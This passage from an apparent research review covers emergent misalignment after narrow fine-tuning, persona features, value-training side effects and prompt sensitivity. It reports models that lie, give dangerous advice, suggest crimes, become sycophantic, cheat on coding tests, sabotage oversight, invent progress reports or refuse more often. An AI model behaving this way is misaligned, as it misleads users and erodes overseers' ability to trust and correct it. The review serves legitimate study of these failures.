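The best-known evidence comes from training on harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

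In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts that might bring out misconduct, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

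Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. When a user asked a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. This matters for preference data because judges are more likely to miss subtle mistakes and pick the answers that contain them.

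Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model. In more realistic training, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

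### Patterns that exist before fine-tuning

The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they singled out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies.

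*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a similar idea during training, on one model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. But blocking the persona-related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The experiment therefore supports a shared cause for the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment, but it doesn't offer a way to teach the first without causing the second.

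The persona features probably come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced them in open models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. A model may need examples of an assistant giving harmful answers, not just text about harmful people, before its own behaviour changes.

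### How the effect weakens with distance

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that the damage is uneven and partly predictable. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They also measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data inside the original model:

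$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, \mu\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations that the original model produces for prompt $x$, and $\mu$ is the average of these lists over the training prompts. The distance is zero when $h(x)$ and $\mu$ point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. GPT-5.4 scored each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

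The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the answers were. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 means the two orderings are exactly opposite and 0 means they are unrelated. It was only −0.07 in the original models, so the trend wasn't simply due to nearby prompts that tended to get worse answers anyway.

The relationship is weaker than −0.73 for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues calculated that figure from scores averaged over up to 20 prompts at a time. The figure also comes from the network layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They took the prompts from a public chatbot site and kept only those that a model could plausibly answer harmfully.

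The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment on ordinary questions by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models told to be evil in a system prompt. The prompted models' behaviour had no consistent relationship with distance. The researchers conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not switch a model to a general evil persona. That rules out the simplest version of the persona explanation, but training could still strengthen a trait that some situations bring out more than others.

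If the effects of beneficial training weaken in the same way as requests become less like the training examples, they will be weakest on the most unfamiliar requests. The August study tested only harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. The researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning largely intact. Average scores for the same question then varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. In the three models they checked, distance had almost no correlation with these changes in score (−0.06 to −0.12). A more detailed measure did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it required scores from the fine-tuned model on other prompts, so a developer could not use it before training.

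### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

An unusual request can also resemble the bad examples in a model's training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen when a few bad examples slip into a large dataset. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings.

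A change of subject could have the same effect. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Neither message asks for anything harmful, and a test set is unlikely to include the fishing message unless someone already suspects that the model misbehaves on topics related to fish.

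Training a misaligned model on good examples afterwards removes most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in their tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, and its misalignment rate fell to nearly zero on standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python format. The Python rate was about ten times the rate on standard questions, but far below the 22.3% that remained after mixing.

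Giving a legitimate reason for the bad behaviour in the training data only partly prevented misalignment on other prompts. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code for purposes such as teaching a security course. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

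These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, with a far larger proportion of deliberately bad data than a careful developer would allow. They show that a narrow cue can bring back broad misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Good behaviour might spread in the same way as bad behaviour, and OpenAI tested this in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues created realistic conversations, each meant to call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a warehouse director wants to install a risky software update on 620 robots so that their lights will look brighter for a visitor. A good answer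 finds a safer way or limits the update to a few robots that are charging.

The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They trained a baseline model with the same amount of computing power but only ordinary data. They then compared the two models on 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, covering topics including deception, cheating on code and health advice. Another model received beneficial training only on health conversations, which again made up 5% of its data.

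| Comparison with the baseline | Evaluations | Better | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health data only, tested on other subjects | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the conversations added to training were about programming. More strikingly, a model whose added data excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

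Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model with all domains did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 must therefore have been about 11.5 points. Real requests may have left less room for improvement, since most are harmless, but the gap suggests that gains on purpose-built tests overstate the improvement users would notice.

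### What OpenAI's comparison isolates

The baseline had equal computing power, so extra training can't explain the gains. To test whether the choice of conversations could, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The behaviour being rewarded therefore mattered more than the subjects of the conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* similarly found that the quality of the answers mattered more than the situation.

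That control used conversations from all the domains, so it does not test the health result separately. The researchers trained the 15 traits together, so it is unclear which trait produced which gain. Their error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so another run might give somewhat different results.

Some of the improvement also came from the trained model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. In cases where both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But on a test of scheming, the two models' scores in those cases were almost identical, at 0.551 and 0.549, so refusals may account for most of the gain on that test.

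The study only modestly supports the idea of a single underlying trait. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment evaluations had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, but if one trait controlled all these behaviours, models that did well on one evaluation would usually do well on the rest. Several partly separate traits would fit the data better.

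Beneficial training also appeared to protect the model from later damage. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered its score on a general misalignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. Some or all of the protection may therefore have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial rewards.

### Side effects of training on a single value

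Training on a desirable trait can also have unwanted effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train open models on one value at a time. They searched four public preference datasets for pairs in which only one answer expressed the value, and marked that answer as preferred. Training on positive values made the models safer. But training on each of the 15 values, including honesty and privacy, made the models use more humanlike language and become more validating and sycophantic (flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong).

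However, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after successive stages of training in three families of open models and found that it arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Preference training can still add to it, as the experiments with single values show.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to predict such side effects before training. They selected the 49 values from Anthropic's constitution that had enough public preference data. For each value, they trained separate copies of four base models, using DPO on 4,000 preference pairs in one version and supervised fine-tuning in another. They then tested each copy on some of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions.

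Let $a$ be how strongly a model favoured some value before the training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ how strongly it did so afterwards. The effect of training on value $v_1$ on a model's support for value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1,v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

where both $a$ and $a'$ refer to $v_2$. The score measures how much of the possible change took place. If support for honesty starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.8 after training on fairness, half of the remaining gap has closed and the score is 0.5. If it falls to 0.3, half of the original support has gone and the score is −0.5.

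Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these scores, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Similarity in the model's activations predicted them better. For this method, a base model wrote answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, and the method took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. Pairs of values with similar differences tended to affect each other more, and the best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45.

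Even a perfect measure of similarity would have reached only about 0.89, because it gives each pair of behaviours a single score, while the side effects depend on which of the two is trained. For example, training on fairness might change honesty more than training on honesty changes fairness.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful for screening but unreliable for any single case. If the scores and predictions follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the method would correctly identify the larger of two randomly chosen side effects about 65% of the time. Using written descriptions would give about 52%, and guessing would give 50%. A developer therefore can't learn much about a rule's side effects from its wording.

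### Predicting one rate from another

Predictions improve when a developer can train the model first and measure the behaviour on familiar requests. In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then measured the same behaviour on others. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, and found that the rates nearly always followed this relationship:

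$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is how often the behaviour occurs on the training subject, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the same rate on another subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay roughly the same for a given pair of subjects, whatever the model and settings.

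Suppose $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe cooking advice about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the cooking rate would rise to about 41%. Common ways of restraining fine-tuning moved models along this line without changing its slope much. They therefore reduced the spread to other behaviours mainly by making the model learn the trained behaviour less strongly.

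Updating only three late layers of the network lowered the slope for unsafe advice. With $\beta = 0.4$ in the same example, the cooking rate would reach about 31% instead of 41%. Sycophancy, however, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers updated.

When fitted to data from every model, the lines accounted for at least 90% of the variation in 14 pairs of subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues then predicted the results for a model they had left out of the fit. In this test, the lines accounted for a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice. In one pair of subjects, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

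Fitting the line also requires measurements on the new subject from at least a few models, so this method can't cover a kind of request that nobody has identified. All the subjects were ordinary requests for advice. A tool call or a message in a rare language would differ from the training data much more than a cooking question differs from a medical one.

### How far developers can rely on the spread

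*Model Spec Midtraining* showed, using cheese preferences, that the examples alone may not determine which trait a model learns. If a developer trains only on good answers to common requests, the pretraining prior determines which of the possible interpretations the model learns. The model's answers to familiar requests would look the same under any of these interpretations, but its answer to a rare request could differ sharply if the interpretations conflict there.

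Explaining the intended values is one remedy, and choosing values that fit together may be another. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted text that violated the values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more reliably when those values had similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict recovery.

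The case for relying on generalisation is strongest for a model's average behaviour. After a change to 5% of its training data, OpenAI's model improved on most evaluations, including some on subjects far from those of the added conversations. Developers can't write training examples for every rare request, so even partial generalisation is valuable.

The evidence that preference training generalises is much weaker for any particular kind of request. Results got significantly worse on three of OpenAI's 53 evaluations. If the same proportion held across 1,000 rare kinds of request, the model would get worse at about 57 of them, and current methods could not reliably predict which. This is only a rough guide, because the evaluations are not a random sample of use. When a mistake on a rare request would be serious, as with advice on an uncommon drug, a developer still has to test that request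 directly and add training data if the model fails.

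## How much prompting still matters after training

When a model fails on an unusual request, its developer can add training data, but the user can usually change only the prompt. How much a better prompt will help depends on why the answer was poor.

### Three jobs of a prompt

A prompt can bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't use when asked plainly. Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 mostly did this, and so does an instruction to work through a problem step by step. A prompt can also correct the model's default behaviour when a request leaves a choice open, such as the length of the answer. And it can supply facts or wishes that the model cannot infer, such as a shop's refund policy or the age of the child who will read the answer.

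Training can replace some prompting. Context distillation and InstructGPT, which outperformed few-shot GPT-3, showed that training can make a model use its abilities without a reminder. Training can also change a model's default behaviour, but every user then gets the new default, and it can't give the model information that only the user has.

A single sentence in a prompt often has more than one effect. "Explain it to a nine-year-old" gives the reader's age and also changes the default level of detail. Comparing prompts helps to separate these effects. If adding "think carefully" is enough to fix an answer, the model already had the information it needed. If general encouragement doesn't fix the answer but stating the reader's age does, the information was missing.

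### The same request in different words

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answer changes when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Rewording adds no facts, so if the quality changes, one wording either brought out the model's ability better or triggered a different default.

Researchers usually measure it by putting the same questions to a model in several wordings. Let $s_{jl}$ be the score on question $j$ with wording $l$. It splits into four parts:

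$$s_{jl} = \mu + a_j + b_l + c_{jl}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how easy the question is, $b_l$ is how good the wording is on average, and $c_{jl}$ is the interaction, meaning how well this wording suits this question in particular. If we take the variance across wordings for each question and average it over the questions, $\mu$ and $a_j$ drop out because they are the same for every wording:

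$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{Var}_l(s_{jl}) = \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

Suppose a model is asked two questions, each in two wordings. If it answers both correctly with wording A and neither with wording B, wording A is better. If A works only for the first question and B only for the second, the wording determines whether the model answers each question correctly, but both wordings average 50%, so comparing the averages would miss the effect.

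Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measured how common the second pattern is. Sadrieh fine-tuned four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose tasks did not appear in training. The test sets had between 5 and 15 wordings each, all written by people. The measure of interaction compares two gaps between the best and worst wording:

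$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap in average score over the whole test set}}{\text{average gap on a single question}}$$

If the best wording scores 80% on a test set and the worst 60%, but the gap on a single question averages 50 points, then $\rho$ is $1 - 20/50$, or 60%. This is a ratio of gaps and not a strict share of variance, so it can differ from the share that $c$ has in the formula above. These are some of the results:

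| Test | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 80% | 78% | 93% | 51% |
| ANLI, third round (does one text follow from another?) | 77% | 77% | 88% | 60% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 72% | 37% | 80% | 26% |
| HellaSwag (how does this text continue?) | 21% | 7% | 18% | 15% |
| Average of all 11 | 56.8% | 53.4% | 65.6% | 40.5% |

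On average, 54% of the sensitivity on single questions came from wordings that suited some questions and not others. HellaSwag was the exception, because a few wordings did badly on nearly all of its questions.

This limits what testing a prompt on typical requests can show. The wording that does best on average may still be the wrong one for a particular question, and this is probably more likely when the question is unlike those in the test.

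### How large the effect is

Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that varied only in details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. In another study from that year, by Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points more with the best. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was slightly more sensitive to the prompt than the 7-billion one. These figures are extremes chosen from many prompts, and the models are several generations old. In the Potsdam experiments, the 8-billion-parameter models gave much steadier answers than the small ones.

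The size of the effect also depends on how researchers score the answers. Scoring by overlap with a reference answer can penalise a correct reply for its form. If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "yes it does", a common version of Rouge-L gives the reply 0.5 out of 1, because only one of its three words matches. A prompt that leads to full sentences would then look worse than one that leads to single words. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring.

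Sadrieh's results partly fit that argument. When the test only checked which listed option the model gave the highest probability, the gap between the best and worst wordings shrank for every model. But Sadrieh thinks this scoring hides real sensitivity to wording, because users don't give the model a list of options to rank. The printed COPA answers support that view. The models always gave one of the two permitted answers, so when the result changed with the wording, the model had chosen a different answer.

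### Attempts to train sensitivity away

The simplest remedy is to train on several wordings of each task instead of one. In the Potsdam experiments, mixing the wordings at random raised the average score on new tasks by 1.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, but did not reliably make answers more consistent. The advantage over training on a single wording was larger on wordings used in training than on new ones, so much of it came from having trained on those same wordings.

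Sadrieh then looked at the updates that different wordings produce. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model, at least two wordings of the same examples called for changes in opposite directions. Averaging these changes, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size. A method called Prompt-TIES reduces the conflict in three steps:

1. For each wording, it discards the smallest fifth of the proposed changes.
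2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining changes and picks the direction with the larger total.
3. It averages only the changes that go in that direction.

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance across wordings in the two small models, on questions the model could answer in at least one wording. It also made one of them less accurate. It had no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computing power.

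More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Sadrieh examined six COPA questions on which an ordinary fine-tuned model had been especially inconsistent. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to four of them in every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong.

Another method trained the model to be consistent by penalising it for producing different outputs for different wordings. In the Llama models, this gave the most consistent outputs of any method on the tasks and wordings used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks.

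After all these methods, the gap between a model's scores with the best and worst wordings was still 34% to 57% of its average score. The models were small, the answers were mostly short, and none of the training used reinforcement learning, so the figures may not apply to current commercial models.

### Why a rewording can be a new input

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation based on what happens inside a model. They compare the internal representations $h_0$ and $h_1$ of two prompts with the same meaning, and ask how far apart the log probabilities of the correct next token $y$ can be. For small differences, the limit is approximately

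$$\big|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\big| \;\le\; \big\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\big\|\cdot\big\|h_1-h_0\big\|$$

The first factor on the right is how strongly the output responds to a change in the representation, and the second is the distance between the two representations. If the model mapped both prompts to nearly the same point, the limit would be close to zero, so the difference in wording could hardly affect the output.

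Liu and Chu found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The output became less responsive in later layers, but not by enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose. In an image classifier they examined for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object instead moved closer together over much of the network's depth.

A high limit doesn't prove that the outputs differ, and the approximation is doubtful at large distances. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. This consistently reduced sensitivity. They also found that the template around a question typically influenced the model's output scores more than the question did. All their models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and some, such as GPT-2, are very old.

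If this account also holds for larger models, training on the usual wording of a common question teaches a model only some of what it needs to answer the same question in unusual words.

### Prompting techniques on newer models

People have developed many general techniques for getting better answers from models, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), assigning an expert role or setting rules. These techniques tell the model little about the user's situation, so they mainly bring out abilities it already has. They should help less as training makes models use those abilities unprompted.

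Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared prompts for three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One prompt contained only the problem, and another also asked the model to think step by step. A third told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must not use common sense or outside knowledge.

| Model | Problems | Problem only | Step by step | With strict rules |
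|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | – | 96.4% | 94.0% |

One problem shows how the rules helped GPT-4o. A host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come, and she has invited 16 people. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered 9. With the rules, it took the problem literally and correctly answered 12. Khan attributes the drop with GPT-5 to the same literalness, which led the more capable model to misread problems it would otherwise have understood.

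The evidence for the drop is stronger than the evidence for the earlier benefit. With GPT-4o, the rules fixed four problems out of 100, which could be chance. GPT-5 solved about 31 fewer of 1,317 problems with the rules than without them, a drop of nearly three times the standard error of the difference. However, Khan ran each prompt only once per problem and tested only one set of rules. Another set might have done less harm.

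Results in programming are more varied. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 218 Python functions. Each model wrote three solutions per function for each of five kinds of prompt, 19,620 in total.

| Older model | Newer model | Effect of structured prompts on the newer model |
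|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Smaller gains than before, or losses |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Large gains from worked examples, with or without wrong ones |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral Large | Gains from right and wrong examples together, less from step-by-step instructions |

The two Mistral models differ in size as well as age, since Mistral Large has 123 billion parameters. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, before most leading models reasoned at length without being asked. Rudyk and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues in which o1-mini, a reasoning model, often did at least as well with a plain instruction as with structured prompts, while GPT-4o still gained substantially from structured prompts.

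The study by Khojah and colleagues, which Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated, helps separate the effect of bringing out an ability from that of supplying information. It tested five additions to a plain programming request. Worked examples and the function's signature, which lists the inputs the function must accept, clearly made the code correct more often. Both give the model information about the code the user needs. Telling the model to act as an expert developer or to think step by step had no significant effect on correctness. Neither did listing the available software packages, so extra information doesn't always help.

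### What automatic prompt search finds

Automatic methods can still improve on human-written prompts after a model has been tuned. Batorski and colleagues compared their trained prompt-writing model with several other search methods, all writing prompts for the same tuned model. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer they need, two human-written instructions scored 66.6% and 69.2%. The prompt-writing model reached 77.1%, and a search that mutates and recombines prompts reached 79.2%. On summaries of chat conversations, the best search method raised the Rouge-L score from 29.0 to 38.1.

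These gains seem to conflict with the finding that prompting techniques matter less on newer models. One reason is that the model is small and dates from 2024. Another is that a prompt search can add information about the task as well as bring out the model's abilities. The search tests prompts on labelled examples and keeps those that score well, so the chosen prompt can reflect how the people who made the dataset distinguished two question types, or how long they thought a summary should be. Even a capable model couldn't know such conventions in advance. Sorting film reviews involves few of them, which may be why accuracy on that task barely rose.

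Prompt search also picks up accidental effects of wording. In summarisation, two nearly identical prompts from the same search method produced markedly different scores. Batorski and colleagues left optimisers such as GEPA out of their comparison because they solve a different problem, which is tuning the instructions of systems that call a model several times.

### Default corrections that go out of date

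Developers of commercial products write long system prompts, partly to correct defaults that would annoy or harm their users. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

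The old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, so the rule was an improvement overall. But it was wrong in some cases, such as very complex code that needs a long explanation, and it could contradict what a user had asked for. The new prompt tells the model to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code. That instruction gives different results in different projects, so it also works in unusual ones.

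Anthropic kept some of the deleted text elsewhere. It moved the instructions for code review and for checking finished work into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and moved advice on using each tool into that tool's description. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much guidance the model can do without, though much of the old prompt had become unnecessary.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends short prompts that describe the result and the conditions it must meet, and leave the method to the model. Older prompts often spelled out each step because earlier models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 those steps can make answers mechanical. The guide also recommends reserving words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions. *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires,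 then adjust it using representative examples.

Keeping an old correction can do harm, because the default it corrects may have changed:

- GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely than earlier models. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the company tells developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise".
- Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a standard instruction against bullet points can now remove structure that an answer needs.
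- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models did. Capitalised warnings that once got a model to use a neglected tool can make these models use it too often.

Defaults don't all change in the direction developers want. Claude Opus 5 tends to write long answers unless the prompt asks for short ones. GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for approval when the user's intent is unclear, and OpenAI supplies several paragraphs of sample instructions for developers who want it to continue without waiting. The newest guides therefore still contain many prompts, but these address one model's habits and may be useless or harmful with the next.

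A short instruction can still bring out an ability in a recent model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to check every claim about its progress against the results of its work. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The model evidently could already check its claims, but didn't do so reliably by default.

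Most of this advice is given without figures, and companies have an interest in presenting their models as easy to use. The advice is better evidence of how developers now write prompts than of how much each instruction matters.

### Facts and wishes the model can't guess

Some information that used to go in a prompt now reaches the model in other ways. GPT-5.5 already has the current UTC date, so OpenAI tells developers to stop stating it. Claude Code automatically saves notes about the user and the work and loads them in later sessions. But OpenAI still tells developers to give GPT-5.5 the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect when either matters, and to describe a project's conventions to GPT-6.2. Similarly, Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the organisation's habits.

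An invented example shows why better training can't remove this need. A charity runs a telephone service that reads a model's answers aloud to blind students. One student asks for the formula that solves a quadratic equation. Anthropic's latest models write mathematics in LaTeX by default, a markup language that most chat pages turn into neatly printed formulas. The answer looks like this in its raw form:

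`x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}`

On a chat page, this is what most people want, but over the telephone the student hears a string of backslashes and brackets. The charity can fix this by adding one sentence to the system prompt: "A speech engine will read your answer aloud, so put all mathematics into words." The model might then tell the student to square b, subtract four times a times c and take the square root, then add the result to minus b or subtract it from minus b, and divide by two times a.

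More preference training would not have prevented the original answer, which did not come from a lack of ability. Suppose that 1 in 500 people who ask this question will hear the answer instead of reading it, and that they send the same words as everyone else. As with minority preferences, the average rating is highest when the model always gives the version that most people want. The best possible default is therefore to give the printed formula every time, even though it doesn't work for anyone who is listening.

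The model could ask each user which version they need. Suppose the inconvenience to the user is 1 for an unsuitable answer and 0.05 for a needless question. The printed formula then causes an average inconvenience of 0.002 per request, while asking causes about 0.05, 25 times as much. Asking is worthwhile only when more than about 5% of users need the less common version. For rarer needs, a model trained to please people on average should neither guess nor ask, so the information has to come from the prompt or the software around the model.

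Giving the reason for an instruction makes it cover more cases. Anthropic recommends that a prompt telling a model never to use ellipses also explain that a speech engine will read the text and can't pronounce them. The model can then work out that tables and unusual symbols, which weren't mentioned, would also cause trouble.

People often don't know what they have left out of a prompt. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* distinguishes what users put in the prompt from what is so obvious to them that they would never write it down, though they would recognise it in a finished answer. Users with common needs rarely notice these omissions because the default already suits them. But a user with an unusual need has to work out why the answer was unsuitable before asking for a better one, which may be hard for the student on the telephone if they have never heard of LaTeX.

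### What tests on common tasks leave open

Nearly all the evidence that prompting matters less comes from familiar tasks, such as school mathematics, writing Python functions and Anthropic's coding evaluations. Training has had the most opportunity to bring out a model's abilities and set good defaults on these tasks. A prompting technique that no longer helps with school mathematics might still help with problems that were rare in training.

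Average scores wouldn't reveal the difference. Suppose a coding test has 1,000 tasks, 20 of them unusual, and a model solves 80% of the unusual tasks and 80% of the rest. A developer then deletes an instruction that the model needed only for the unusual tasks, and its success rate on them falls to 40%. The overall score drops by 0.8 points, to 79.2%. The standard error of such a score is about 1.3 points, so the developer could reasonably report no measurable loss.

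An instruction in the system prompt applies to every request, so a rule that slightly improves common answers can ruin uncommon ones without lowering the average. The rule about comments may have done this for complex code. Deleting most of Claude Code's system prompt could therefore have improved or worsened the answers to unusual requests, and the published result is compatible with both.

Developers could find out by running a set of unusual requests through both versions of the prompt. They would also need to test each request with the missing facts added, since a model that fails for lack of information needs a different remedy from one that misuses the information it has. None of the prompting studies described here did this. Until someone does, the safest inference is that general techniques and old corrections are worth removing if a test shows no benefit, while facts about the user's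 situation are still worth stating, especially when that situation is uncommon.

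## Measuring failure rates on real conversations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, and its average score depends on which prompts its makers chose. Even a random sample of 1,000 real requests would probably include none of a type that makes up one in 10,000, so the average would usually be the same whether the model handled that type well or always failed on it. Developers also collect prompts that models tend to get wrong. These expose failures efficiently, but they don't show how often users encounter those failures. In 2026, OpenAI began publishing estimates of how often failures occur, which it makes by rerunning random samples of real conversations with a new model before release.

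### Hard prompts and typical prompts

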